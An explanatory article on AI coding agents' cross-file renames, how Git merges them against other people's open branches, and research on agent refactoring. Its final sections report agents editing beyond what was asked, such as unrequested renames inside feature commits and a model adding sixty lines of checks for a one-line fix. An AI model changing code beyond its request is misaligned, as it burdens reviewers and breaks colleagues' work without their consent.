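# Cross-file renames by AI coding agents and their conflicts with other people's open branches

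## What is a cross-file rename, and how does Git combine it with other work?

A cross-file rename changes the name of one symbol in a program and edits several files to do so. A symbol is any element that programmers name, such as a function, variable, field, class or module. Its declaration is the code that defines it, and a reference is any other place that uses it by name, such as a function call or an import. Renaming only the declaration would leave the references pointing to a name that no longer exists, so a rename has to update every reference in every file.

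Renaming is a form of refactoring. Mahmoudi, Nadi and Tsantalis, in *Are Refactorings to Blame?*, quote the usual definition, by Martin Fowler and colleagues: a change to the internal structure of software that makes it "easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its observable behavior". A correct rename helps people read the code and makes no difference to anyone running the program.

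Developers have long made cross-file renames by hand or with an editor's help. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Copilot now make them too. These AI systems plan, edit and test code over many steps and can submit the result for review. Meanwhile, other people are usually editing the same project, each on a separate line of work, and Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, has to combine everyone's changes.

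### A rename, line by line

For example, a small Python billing program might have one file that defines a function to fetch an invoice from a database, and three other files that call it.

```
store.py
1  import database
2
3  def get_data(invoice_id):
4      return database.find("invoices", invoice_id)

remind.py
1  from store import get_data
2
3  def reminder(invoice_id):
4      invoice = get_data(invoice_id)
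5      return f"Please pay {invoice['amount']}"

report.py
1  from store import get_data
2
3  def total(invoice_ids):
4      return sum(get_data(i)["amount"] for i in invoice_ids)

api.py
1  import store
2
3  def show(invoice_id):
4      return store.get_data(invoice_id)
```

The name `get_data` tells a reader almost nothing. Suppose an agent decides on `load_invoice`. These are the lines it must change:

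| File and line | What the line holds | After the rename |
|---|---|---|
| store.py, 3 | declaration | `def load_invoice(invoice_id):` |
| remind.py, 1 | reference (import) | `from store import load_invoice` |
| remind.py, 4 | reference (call) | `invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)` |
| report.py, 1 | reference (import) | `from store import load_invoice` |
| report.py, 4 | reference (call) | `return sum(load_invoice(i)["amount"] for i in invoice_ids)` |
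| api.py, 4 | reference (call) | `return store.load_invoice(invoice_id)` |

The rename changes six lines in four files. Line 1 of api.py stays the same because it imports the whole module without naming the function. Git records an edited line as one line deleted and one added, so the rename's churn (lines added plus lines deleted) is 12.

### Two ways to carry it out

The older way is to search for the text and replace it. A program such as grep, which lists every line in a set of files that matches a pattern, finds the six lines, and an editor or a one-line script then puts in the new text. The search compares only characters, so if the program also contains a function called `forget_data`, a careless replacement turns it into `forload_invoice`. Searching only for whole words avoids that mistake, but the replacement would still rename a `get_data` method that belongs to an unrelated class,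 such as a weather feed.

The second way uses a language server, which GitHub describes as a process that supplies features specific to one programming language, such as jumping to a definition or renaming a symbol. Editors and servers communicate through an open standard called the Language Server Protocol (LSP). To rename `get_data`, the editor sends the server the symbol's position and new name. The server has already analysed the project and worked out which names refer to which declarations, so it can compute a list of edits for the editor to apply. docs.rs' *laburnum 1.17.0*, the documentation of a programming library, describes the same division of work for the rename request. The list doesn't include `forget_data` or the weather feed, because neither refers to the declaration in store.py.

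According to GitHub, the server "reliably updates every reference across the project", but that can only be true of references the server's analysis can resolve. Four additions to the billing program would cause problems for one or both methods.

| Where the name turns up | Text search for `get_data` | Language server |
|---|---|---|
| A string, here in a test that swaps in a fake function: `patch("store.get_data")` | finds it | usually misses it, because a string is data |
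| A configuration file: `loader: store.get_data` | finds it, if the search covers that file | usually misses it, because the file is not program code |
| Reflection, where a running program looks up its own parts by name: `getattr(store, "get_" + kind)` | misses it, because the full name appears nowhere | misses it |
| Dynamically typed code, where nothing declares what kind of thing `source` is: `source.get_data(7)` | finds it, but cannot tell whose `get_data` this is | may miss it |

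In Python, these leftovers cause no error until the program reaches the line or reads the file that contains them. A text search for the old name after a language-server rename would catch the first two kinds and at least list the last for someone to check.

The programming language also affects how much a text search finds. When GitHub (2026) announced a preview of a C++ language server for Copilot's command-line agent, it explained that text search gives incomplete results in C++ because of macros, templates, include hierarchies and build settings. For instance, a macro can join `get_` and `data` into one name before compilation, so a search for `get_data` won't find calls written this way. Without the server, Copilot runs one grep search after another, and some of the results are irrelevant.

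### What coding agents use

The makers' documentation covers renaming by text editing and through a language server. Text editing works everywhere, while the language-server method depends on what the user has installed and where the agent runs.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has an edit tool that replaces an exact string with a new one, both supplied by the agent. The tool applies the change only if the old string occurs exactly once in the file, or if the agent has set `replace_all`, which replaces every occurrence. In the billing program, remind.py would need either two edits or one with `replace_all`. Claude Code finds the files to edit by searching with grep or a similar tool. Its dedicated Grep tool, included by default on Windows, searches line by line unless the agent specifies otherwise. It skips files that Git is set to ignore in the project, which often include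 generated code and local settings.

Claude Code also has a language-server tool that can find all references to a symbol. It reports type errors after each edit, which should expose some of the references that a rename missed. However, its listed operations don't include renaming, so the agent can get a precise list of places from the server but still writes the new name as text. The tool works only after the user installs a plugin for the language, and it doesn't work in cloud sessions.

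OpenAI also documents renaming through text edits. Its guide *Apply Patch*, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, lists renaming symbols across many files as one use of its patch tool. The model writes a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, with one file per operation, and the developer's software applies it. In the guide's example, the model renames `fib()` to `fibonacci()` where one file declares the function and another imports and calls it. The guide lets developers decide whether one failed patch should undo the others. If it does not, a rename can be applied in only some of the files. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, written for an earlier model, includes a recommended prompt that tells the agent to search with `rg`, a faster relative of grep, and to use a script instead of patches when that is more efficient, such as for replacing a string across a codebase.

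Copilot's command-line agent has a true rename operation. According to GitHub's documentation, once the user has installed and configured a language server, the agent automatically uses it in preference to text search. Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), a set of release notes, announced a rename tool, built on the same kind of language support, for agents to use. The notes also say that agents have "a strong preference for using grep instead", which they call inferior for this purpose. They suggest naming the tool in the request, as in "Use #rename and change the name of fib to fibonacci", but give no figure for how often agents fail to use it.

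Kiro, the coding agent from Amazon Web Services, relies on a language server for renaming. According to Kiro's *Code intelligence* documentation, renaming works only in the desktop editor and the command line, and some language servers do not support it. A user can ask for a dry run first, which in the documentation's example reports that a rename would change 12 occurrences in 5 files. Before making the edit, Kiro asks for permission for each file. If a file changes after Kiro computes the edit but before it applies it, Kiro refuses the edit because the positions may no longer be correct.

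That check covers the files on one machine. A rename by either method edits only one version of the project, and an active project has several versions at once.

### Branches, pull requests and the three-way merge

Git stores a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of all the files, with a link to the commit or commits it was based on. A branch is a line of commits that starts from the shared code and continues separately. Most projects keep the shared code on a branch named `main`. A branch that starts from it is an open branch until someone merges it back. In many teams, the author asks to merge a branch by opening a pull request, which colleagues usually review before accepting.

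Mahmoudi and colleagues explain that almost all merge tools, including Git's, use a three-way merge. It compares the latest commits on the two branches with their common ancestor, the most recent commit from which both descend. Git needs the ancestor because if a line is present in one branch and missing from the other, either one side added it or the other deleted it, and only the earlier version shows which.

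Suppose the billing program has a five-line settings file. Anna and Ben each start a branch from the same commit and edit the file.

| Line | Common ancestor | Anna | Ben | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `currency = "EUR"` | `currency = "USD"` | unchanged | Anna's line |
| 2 | `due_days = 30` | unchanged | unchanged | the old line |
| 3 | `reminders = 1` | `reminders = 2` | `reminders = 2` | the line both wrote |
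| 4 | `language = "en"` | unchanged | unchanged | the old line |
| 5 | `footer = "Thanks"` | `footer = "Thank you"` | `footer = "Many thanks"` | conflict |

Anna's pull request goes in first, and since nobody else has touched `main`, the file there now matches hers. When Ben's turn comes, Git looks up the common ancestor, which is still the commit they both started from. It compares the ancestor with `main`, then the ancestor with Ben's branch, and lines up the two sets of changes. On line 1 only Anna's side differs from the ancestor, so Git takes her version. On line 3 both sides differ from the ancestor but agree with each other, and Git accepts the change once. On line 5 they differ from the ancestor and from each other. Git has no basis for choosing, so it writes both versions into the file between markers and stops:

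```
currency = "USD"
due_days = 30
reminders = 2
language = "en"
<<<<<<< HEAD
footer = "Thank you"
=======
footer = "Many thanks"
>>>>>>> ben
```

`HEAD` here refers to the branch that receives the merge. Ben, or an agent working for him, picks a footer, deletes the markers and finishes the merge. Git then records a merge commit, which has two parents instead of the usual one.

The unchanged lines 2 and 4 matter in this example because Git treats edits to adjacent lines as overlapping. If Anna had changed only line 1 and Ben only line 2, Git would have reported a conflict even though they had edited different settings.

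Git can also run a trial merge, which is a merge done only to see the result. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, ran trial merges on pairs of pull requests by coding agents. They looked up the common ancestor with `git merge-base` and then had Git perform the three-way merge in memory, without touching any working files. An exit code of 0 meant a clean merge and 1 meant a conflict.

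Git's standard merge compares lines of text. It does not record that line 4 of report.py calls a function declared in store.py, although some experimental merge methods do account for such links.

### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

Ben's footer is an example of a textual conflict, where a merge stops because both sides changed the same or adjacent lines, or because one side deleted what the other edited. Textual conflicts can also involve whole files. Mahmoudi and colleagues list six types of conflict that Git reports, including "modify/delete", where one branch edits a file that the other removes, and "add/add", where both create a file with the same name but different contents. Three of the six have "rename" in their label, which refers to renaming a file. Renaming a function inside a file does not trigger them.

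Xu and colleagues distinguish two further layers of conflict that can occur even when the text merges cleanly. In a build conflict, the merged code fails to compile or fails static checks, which automatically examine code without running it. For example, Anna adds a second required argument to `get_data` while Ben, in another file, adds the call `get_data(7)`. Each branch is correct by itself, but after the merge Ben's call lacks the new argument. Xu and colleagues associate this kind of conflict mostly with statically typed languages such as Java, where the merged program would not compile. Python has no such compiler, so unless the team runs a type checker, the mistake appears only when the program runs Ben's line.

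In a semantic conflict, Git merges the changes without reporting a conflict and the code compiles, but it behaves wrongly. For example, Anna changes `get_data` to return amounts in cents, while Ben adds the condition `if invoice["amount"] > 500`, meaning 500 euros. After the merge, Ben's condition applies to every invoice above five euros. Only a test of that rule or a person who has read both changes would catch the error.

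## Which open branches does a rename break, and how?

Suppose the billing program has grown to 20,000 lines, and `get_data` now has 60 references in 24 files besides its declaration in store.py. An agent renames it to `load_invoice`, which changes 61 lines, and the team merges the rename into `main`. Eight people have open branches that started before the rename. Each of them now merges the new `main` into their branch.

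The program and the people are imaginary. The code samples use short files from early in the program's development, and this section describes the rename's effect on each branch as if no other branch were open.

| Owner | Change on the open branch | What happens when the owner merges `main` |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | edits a line that calls `get_data` | conflict |
| Ben | edits the line below a call | conflict |
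| Chloe | adds a new call to `get_data` | clean merge, but the new call fails |
| David | renames `get_data` to `fetch_invoice` | conflicts at all 61 lines |
| Elif | moves a file that calls `get_data` | clean merge, and the program works |
| Farid | deletes a file that calls `get_data` | conflict |
| Grace | edits lines far from any reference | clean merge, and the program works |
| Hugo | adds another function called `load_invoice` | clean merge, but the program does the wrong thing |

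### Edits on or next to a renamed line

Anna has changed line 4 of remind.py so that the program converts the invoice number to an integer before looking it up. The rename changed the same line. Git prints `CONFLICT (content): Merge conflict in remind.py` and leaves this in the file:

```
from store import load_invoice

def reminder(invoice_id):
<<<<<<< HEAD
    invoice = get_data(int(invoice_id))
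=======
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
>>>>>>> main
    return f"Please pay {invoice['amount']}"
```

`HEAD` is Anna's branch this time. She has to write `invoice = load_invoice(int(invoice_id))`, a line that neither side contains. She loses her conversion if she keeps the version from `main`, while her own version calls `get_data`, which the file no longer imports because Git has already taken the new import on line 1. The `-Xours` option, described in Git's *merge strategies* documentation, settles every conflict in favour of the receiving branch, so using it to get through a rename quickly puts the old name back wherever there was a conflict.

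Ben has only changed the wording of the reminder on line 5, which doesn't mention `get_data`. He gets a conflict too:

```
<<<<<<< HEAD
    invoice = get_data(invoice_id)
    return f"Reminder: please pay {invoice['amount']}"
=======
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    return f"Please pay {invoice['amount']}"
>>>>>>> main
```

Ben takes the first line from `main` and the second from his own branch. The repair is easy, but he has to understand a rename unrelated to his work.

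An open branch can conflict with a rename if it edits the renamed line or the line directly above or below it, because Git's line-merging code, by Libenzi and Schindelin, requires at least one unchanged line between separate changes. Inserting a new line directly above or below the renamed line also causes a conflict.

Dissanayake (2015), in *Inexplicable merge conflict produced when when lines next to each other are changed*, complained about this rule on Git's mailing list. People at his company often edited lines close together and got conflicts that other merge tools resolved automatically. Jeff King, a Git developer, replied that he knew of no setting that would help. Changing the merge strategy would not help either, because all the strategies use the same line-merging code. The company could use a different merge program for those files, but King suggested that it might not want to,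 since two edits so close together have a good chance of affecting each other's meaning.

JGit, a version of Git written in Java, once merged neighbouring edits without a conflict. Halstrick's *Fixed merge algorithm regarding adjacent modifications* made it report a conflict, as Git does, partly for compatibility and partly because JGit had produced some badly wrong merges. When one of the edits is a rename, the conflict is usually unnecessary, because the function's new name doesn't affect the wording of Ben's reminder.

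When even one line separates two changes, Git merges them without reporting a conflict. King (2019), in *xdl_merge surprisingly does not recognize content conflict*, examined a merge of Git's own source code in which the two sides had added different versions of a check to the same function. One version stops the program with an error, and the other only prints a warning. A single blank line separated the additions, so Git kept both and reported no conflict.

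### New calls to the old name

Chloe has added a function for final notices at the end of remind.py. When she wrote it, `get_data` was the right name. Her new lines don't touch any line that the rename changed, so Git merges the file without a word:

```
from store import load_invoice

def reminder(invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    return f"Please pay {invoice['amount']}"

def final_notice(invoice_id):
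    invoice = get_data(invoice_id)
    return f"Last reminder: {invoice['amount']}"
```

`get_data` no longer exists. The agent updated every reference it could see, but Chloe's call was only on her branch, which wasn't part of the version the agent was working on. Even a language server with perfect analysis would have missed the call.

In a compiled language, a rename causes a build conflict when an open branch adds a call to the old name. *Effective Software Merging in the Presence of Object-Oriented Refactorings*, by Dig, Manzoor and colleagues, gives an example from a small Java program that simulates an office network. One programmer writes a test that calls a method named `send`, while another renames `send` to `sendPacket`. The text merges, but the test doesn't compile. Dig and colleagues call such an error "easy to catch, though it is annoying to fix".

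In Python, the time of the failure depends on how the new code refers to the function.

| What the branch added | When it fails after the merge | Python's error |
|---|---|---|
| a new file containing `from store import get_data` | when the program loads that file | `ImportError` |
| a call `get_data(7)` in a file whose import the rename updated | when that line runs | `NameError` |
| a call `store.get_data(7)` | when that line runs | `AttributeError` |

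An import at the top of a new file usually fails early, because any test that loads the file runs the import. Chloe's call fails only when the company sends somebody a final notice. If her code is inside a block that catches all errors and carries on, the notice might never go out.

Testing each branch separately doesn't catch the error. Chloe's tests passed before the merge because `get_data` still existed on her branch, and the agent's tests passed because its version had no final notices. To catch it, a test has to run the new function in the merged code. A type checker or a search for `get_data` after the merge would also find the undefined name, which Chloe can then fix by changing one word.

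Merging in the other order gives the same broken program. If Chloe's branch merges while the rename is still waiting for review, the rename still merges cleanly, and `main` calls a function that no longer exists. In this case, the agent or whoever is looking after its pull request has to fix the call.

### Two renames of the same function

David's branch also renames `get_data`, but to `fetch_invoice`. Both sides have changed the declaration and all 60 references in different ways, so Git reports conflicts in 25 files. It may show fewer than 61 conflict blocks, because Libenzi and Schindelin's code joins two conflicts when no more than three lines lie between them. In remind.py, for example, the import on line 1 and the call on line 4 become one block.

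David can abandon the merge, rename `fetch_invoice` to `load_invoice` on his own branch and merge again, instead of resolving every conflict by hand. His rename also updates any calls to `fetch_invoice` that he added. Both sides then use the new name, so most of the conflicts disappear. For the same reason, two agents that independently rename `get_data` to `load_invoice` cause each other little trouble.

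Dig and colleagues point out that version-control systems also report a conflict when two programmers rename different functions or variables on the same line. Line 4 of report.py contains both `get_data` and `invoice_ids`, so David would still have had a conflict there if he had only shortened `invoice_ids` to `ids`.

### Moved and deleted files

Elif has moved remind.py into a folder called mail without changing its contents. Git's default merge strategy, `ort`, detects the move and applies the agent's edits to mail/remind.py, so Elif doesn't need to do anything.

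Git recognises a moved file by how similar its contents are to the old one. If Elif had also rewritten most of the file, Git might have treated her work as one deleted file and one new file. She would then have had the same conflict as Farid, who has deleted remind.py because the company no longer sends reminders. The agent has edited the file that Farid removed. The message, as it stands in *merge-ort*, the source code of the default strategy, would begin like this:

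```
CONFLICT (modify/delete): remind.py deleted in HEAD and modified in main.
```

Git leaves the version from `main` in Farid's working tree, and he deletes it again and finishes the merge. Deleting it would not be enough for Elif, because her rewritten copy still calls `get_data` and she would have to correct that call herself.

Moving a function between files is harder for Git than moving a whole file. Mahmoudi and colleagues describe a case where Alice moves a function to another file while Bob adds one line to it in the original file. The conflict shows the entire function on Bob's side and nothing on Alice's. Bob may think the conflict is large, but he only needs to add his line to the copy in the other file. The same happens if a branch moves `reminder` out of remind.py while the agent renames the call inside it. The branch's owner has to delete the old copy from remind.py and put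 the new name into the moved copy, which the conflict doesn't show.

Grace's branch merges cleanly and works because she edited a different part of the program, or perhaps a part of an affected file far from the renamed lines. An explanation in the Git mailing list thread *possibly a spurious conflict in a three way merge* gives the example of changes to lines 1 and 101, which are far enough apart to merge independently.

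### When the new name is already taken

Hugo has never touched `get_data`. He has added a function at the end of store.py that looks up old invoices in an archive, and he happened to call it `load_invoice`. Here is the merged file:

```
import database

def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    return database.find("invoices", invoice_id)

def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    return database.find("archive", invoice_id)
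```

Git merges both changes because an unchanged line separates them. Python also accepts the file, but when a file defines the same function twice, the second definition replaces the first. All the references that the agent updated therefore now point to the second function, which searches the archive. Even if the agent checked whether the new name was already in use, it would have found no uses in its own version of the project.

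Two methods with the same name and parameters won't compile in one Java class, but a subclass can define a method with the same name and parameters as one it inherits. The subclass's version overrides the inherited one, so a merge can create an override that nobody intended.

Ellis, Nadi and Dig (2021), in *Operation-based Refactoring-aware Merging*, built an example from several real conflicts in which a rename clashes with a method added on another branch. One developer moves two checks from a longer method into a new method called `validateObject`. On the other branch, a colleague renames `validateReader` to `validateObject`. Git doesn't report the shared name because the developers changed different lines. Ellis and colleagues warn that the accidental override could cause errors that nobody notices until after the software's release.

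Dig and colleagues give an example of such an error at run time in a network simulation. One programmer renames `send`, which passes a packet on through the network, to `sendPacket`. Another adds a method called `sendPacket` to a subclass used for testing and leaves it empty to imitate a network that loses packets. After the merge, the program compiles, but when an older test in that subclass calls `sendPacket` to send a packet, Java runs the empty method and nothing is sent. Once somebody notices the problem, they can fix it by giving the newly added method another name, such as `losePacket`.

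For Hugo, a search for the new name after the merge would find two declarations. An owner who searches only for the old name would miss them.

### Does a rename conflict with every open branch?

Grace's branch is a counterexample to some programmers' warning that a wide rename will conflict with every open branch, but there might be very few branches like hers. Simple probability can give a rough estimate of how common they are. The figures below are illustrative because they come from the imaginary program and a few convenient assumptions.

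The 60 references expose three lines each, or 180 of the program's 20,000 lines (0.9%). The declaration adds three more, which barely changes the result. If a branch edits 30 single lines scattered at random, each edit misses the exposed lines with probability 0.991, and all 30 miss them with probability 0.991^30, or about 76%. The branch therefore has about a 24% chance of a textual conflict.

In general, with *r* references, *N* lines in the program and *k* scattered edits, the chance is

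1 − (1 − 3*r*/*N*)^*k*

Five such branches total 150 edits, and the chance that at least one branch conflicts is about 74%. The person who made the rename is therefore likely to hear a complaint, even though about three in four branches merge without a conflict. The warning may have come from such complaints.

| References | Lines exposed | One branch, 5 edits | One branch, 30 edits | At least one of five branches, 30 edits each |
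|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.09% | 0.4% | 3% | 13% |
| 60 | 0.9% | 4% | 24% | 74% |
| 600 | 9% | 38% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The warning is close to true for any branch of moderate size if the symbol has 600 references, but wrong nearly every time if it has six. To tell which row applies, a team would need to know how many references the symbol has and how much each branch has changed.

The weakest assumption is that the position of each edited line is independent of the others, because people usually change several adjacent lines at once. If the 30 edited lines form three blocks of ten, each block conflicts when a reference lies inside it or directly next to it. That gives twelve possible positions per block, compared with three for a single edited line. With 60 well-separated references, the chance of a conflict is 3.6% per block and about 10% for the branch, less than half the earlier figure.

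Clustering can also push the risk up. Someone working on invoices will edit the files that use `get_data`, while someone working on the login page will not. If the 24 affected files have 200 lines each, the 180 exposed lines make up 3.75% of those files. A branch with all 30 of its edits scattered across them then has a 68% chance of a conflict, and a branch with no edits there has no chance of one. The average of 24% may describe neither branch, so a team can estimate its risk better by listing which branches touch the affected files.

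The model also counts only the conflicts that Git reports. It leaves out Chloe's missing function and Hugo's duplicate name, so the share of branches that need some repair is higher than these percentages. But a conflict it counts may take only ten seconds to fix, as Ben's did.

### Renaming a module or a package

Renaming a module puts more branches at risk than renaming one of its functions. In Python, a module takes its name from its file, so to rename `store` to `invoices`, the agent must move store.py to invoices.py and change the import line in every file that uses any part of it. If store.py declares a dozen functions, that includes files that have never used `get_data`. A file that imports the whole module, such as api.py, needs a new import on line 1 and a change wherever it writes `store.` before a function's name.

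Those import lines are also in a bad place. Python programmers normally keep imports together at the top of the file, and a branch that starts using another module adds a line there. Suppose a branch adds an import for tax rates just below the import from `store`:

```
import json
<<<<<<< HEAD
from store import get_data
from tax import vat_rate
=======
from invoices import get_data
>>>>>>> main
```

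The owner needs the second line from the branch and the new first line from `main`. Even without a rename, two branches conflict if each adds a line in the same spot in an import block. A reply in the mailing-list thread *git merge reports conflict when two branches add independent methods* explains that if Git kept both lines, it would also keep both versions when two people had written contradictory steps in a recipe.

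The random-edit model badly underestimates this risk. A 200-line file has 201 places where a new line could go, and two of them touch the renamed import, so a line inserted at random has a 1% chance of a conflict. But a new import goes in the import block. If that block has ten imports, there are only eleven places to put it, and two still touch the renamed one, so the chance is 18%. A branch that adds one import to each of five affected files has about a 63% chance of at least one conflict, compared with about 5% for five new lines placed at random in the same files. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrative.

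Two common habits make conflicts more likely. Many teams keep imports in alphabetical order, so the renamed line moves from S to I, and a branch can conflict with it in either position. Programmers also import several functions on one line, as in `from store import get_data, save_data`. A branch that adds a third function to that line conflicts with the rename because both edit the same line.

Git treats the moved file itself separately from the import lines. Going by its documentation and the conflict types that Mahmoudi and colleagues define, the outcome depends on what the other branch did:

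| On the open branch | When `main` has renamed store.py to invoices.py |
|---|---|
| the owner edited lines in store.py | Git applies the edits to invoices.py, unless they overlap with other changes |
| the owner deleted store.py | rename/delete conflict |
| the owner renamed store.py to billing.py | rename/rename conflict |
| the owner added an unrelated file called invoices.py | rename/add conflict |

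A deletion can take some thought to resolve. If the branch's owner split store.py into two new files, somebody has to decide which of them the imports of `invoices` should now use. Git's conflict message gives both the old and new paths of the renamed file. It used to give only the new path, which the branch's owner had never seen, and a change to Git's *merge-recursive* code later added the old one.

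Renaming a package, which is a folder of modules, can also cause problems for files that an open branch adds. If the agent renames the folder billing to invoicing while an open branch adds billing/tax.py, the agent can't move that file because it doesn't exist on the agent's version. Git's *Directory rename detection* documentation explains that if all the old files have moved from one folder to another, Git infers that the new file probably belongs there too. According to Git's configuration manual, the `merge.directoryRenames` setting controls whether Git moves the new file, leaves it in the old folder or reports a conflict. By default, Git reports a conflict, and the branch's owner chooses where the file goes.

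Git doesn't always infer a folder rename correctly. If the old folder still exists on both sides, perhaps because the agent left one file behind, Git doesn't count the folder as renamed. If the agent split the folder in two, Git picks the destination that received the most files, which may be the wrong one for `tax.py`. Some forms of rebasing, where Git replays a branch's commits on top of the new `main` instead of merging, don't always detect a renamed folder.

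Git doesn't change the contents of tax.py, wherever the file ends up. If it contains `from billing.store import get_data`, it fails as soon as the program loads it, because that package no longer exists.

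## How often do coding agents rename things, and are the new names better?

In *Agentic Refactoring* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues found that renames make up a larger share of refactoring by coding agents than by people, but most of the difference comes from variables and parameters. Those renames usually stay inside one method, so they risk conflicts with few open branches. Renames of methods, which other files can call, make up almost the same share for agents and people.

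### Counting renames in agents' commits

Horikawa and colleagues started from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. They kept commits that changed at least one Java file, then removed merge commits, copied projects, and projects that looked like coursework or tutorials. This left 14,998 commits from 12,256 pull requests in 1,613 projects.

They then ran RefactoringMiner on each commit. It parses the code before and after a commit into syntax trees, compares the trees and reports which of 103 kinds of refactoring took place. If a method called `get_data` disappears and one with the same body appears as `load_invoice`, the program should report a method rename. Its F-score, which falls if a tool misses refactorings or reports false ones, is 99.5% on its developers' benchmark. RefactoringMiner found 51,412 refactorings in 5,789 of the commits. A renamed method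 counts once whether it has three references or 600, so the totals don't show how many files each rename changed.

Horikawa and colleagues calculated each kind's share of the 32,611 refactorings in commits whose messages suggested that refactoring was intended. They compared these shares with figures on human refactoring from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

| Kind of rename | Agents | Humans | Where the references usually are |
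|---|---|---|---|
| variable | 7.6% | 3.3% | in the same method |
| parameter | 4.9% | 3.0% | in the same method |
| attribute (a field of a class) | 5.3% | 4.3% or less | in the same class, or in any file if the field is open to other classes |
| method | 4.3% | 4.4% | in any file |

Horikawa and colleagues list only the three most common refactorings in each group. Attribute renames aren't on the human list, so their human share is at most 4.3%, the share of the third most common refactoring. Class renames, which can also cross files, are on neither list.

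Variable and parameter renames together account for 12.5% of the agents' refactorings and 6.3% of the humans'. Attribute and method renames account for 9.6% of the agents' and at most 8.7% of the humans'. The second gap may be as small as one percentage point, and many attribute renames stay inside one file because Java programmers usually make fields private. The figures show that agents do more local renaming, but they are weak evidence that agents do more cross-file renaming.

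Whether a parameter rename is local or cross-file depends on the language. Java callers pass arguments by position and never write the parameter's name. In Python, a caller can write `get_data(invoice_id=7)`, and renaming the parameter to `number` would break that call, even in another file.

Horikawa and colleagues give an example of a cross-file rename in which an agent changed method names in several files of the 2006Scape project to make them consistent.

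### Renames per commit

The share of refactorings that are renames doesn't show how often agents rename things. If agents did half as much refactoring as people, an equal share of method renames would mean half as many renames. *Contextualizing Rename Decisions using Refactorings and Commit Messages*, by Peruma, Mkaouer and colleagues, provides counts for estimating a rough human rate, taken from the full history of 800 Java projects and collected in 2019. It reports 711,495 refactorings in 748,001 commits, and 53.5% of the refactorings were renames. That percentage is much higher than Horikawa and colleagues' figures, but the version of RefactoringMiner used in the 2019 data recognised only 28 kinds of refactoring, so renames made up a larger share of those it detected. Dividing the number of renames by the number of commits avoids this problem.

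| Renames per 100 commits | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| variable | 17 to 26 | 11 |
| attribute | 12 to 18 | 18 |
| method | 9 to 15 | 11 |

These rates are calculated from the two studies' totals. The lower figure for agents includes only the commits with a refactoring message. The higher one also includes the remaining commits, on the assumption that they contained the same mix of refactorings. The human rates are probably too low for a fair comparison, because Peruma and colleagues counted every commit in a project, while all the agents' commits changed Java code.

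On these numbers, agents rename variables more often than people do, and rename attributes and methods about as often. One method rename for every 7 to 11 agent commits is still a lot for a team whose agents produce dozens of commits a day. Horikawa and colleagues found that five commits contained 32% of the class moves made by agents, so renames may also be concentrated in a few commits rather than spread evenly.

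OpenAI's Codex produced 89.3% of the commits in Horikawa and colleagues' data, and Claude Code produced only 0.6% (86 commits), so the results reflect Codex more than agents in general. The data were collected in 2025 from public Java projects that adopted agents early, and the agents are older than those in use now. People may have edited some of the code before committing it, which is why Horikawa and colleagues call their subject collaboration between humans and AI.

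### Did anyone ask for the renames?

Of the 51,412 refactorings, 18,801 (36.6%) were in commits that Horikawa and colleagues did not label as agentic refactoring. They suggest that agents often refactor nearby code while adding a feature or fixing a bug. The lack of that label does not mean the refactoring was unrequested.

A commit got the label if it contained a refactoring and its message matched one of 87 patterns, such as "Renam*" or "Code cleanup". The message describes the finished work, which may not match how the developer worded the request. For example, a developer might ask an agent to add final notices to the billing program and give `get_data` a clearer name. If the agent's commit message is "Final notices for overdue invoices", the rename goes in the unlabelled group even though the developer asked for it.

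The opposite mistake is also possible, because the patterns include words as general as "Fix*", "Add*" and "Chang*". If an agent fixed a crash, renamed three methods without being asked, and described the commit as "Fix crash", the commit would get the label. When Horikawa and colleagues had a language model judge the purpose of the 3,907 labelled commits, it classified 446 as bug fixes. Discussions in the pull requests might have shown who wanted each refactoring, but the researchers did not analyse them. The 36.6% also covers all kinds of refactoring, with no separate figure for renames.

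The 1,882 unlabelled commits that contained refactoring averaged about ten refactorings each, compared with just over eight in the labelled commits. A reviewer who opens one of these unlabelled commits expecting a new feature may also have a lot of renaming and restructuring to check.

Many requests neither ask for a rename nor rule one out. "Improve maintainability", for example, leaves the agent to decide what to change. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) gave an agent this goal for 24,620 programs in C++, Java and Python. The agent worked on every program twice, once on its own judgement and once with a tool that reported specific design problems. With the tool's reports, it shifted from cosmetic edits towards changes in the code's structure. This suggests that a more specific diagnosis changes which edits the agent chooses. The experiment can't show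 how far a vague request leads to cross-file renames, because the programs were single files and the agent ran on a fairly small open model.

### Edits beyond the request

Two studies from 2026 measure how much unneeded code models change, but their methods make renames hard to see.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Because they had made the bugs, they knew the smallest possible fix, which never touched more than two lines. In one function that needed only a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly checks on the input. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced excess editing in all 50 combinations of model and settings.

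Zhu and colleagues measured excess editing by counting the tokens, such as names, operators and brackets, that a model inserted, deleted or replaced. Renaming a variable that occurs five times adds five replacements, which the total doesn't distinguish from any other five. The researchers described rewritten data flow, defensive checks and changed outputs in the largest edits. The functions the models edited averaged about ten lines and stood alone, so there were no other files in which to rename anything.

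Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied whole projects in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They took 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written through Copilot's command-line agent and divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' own patches. Under a stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour, developers' patches had the smaller share of unneeded blocks.

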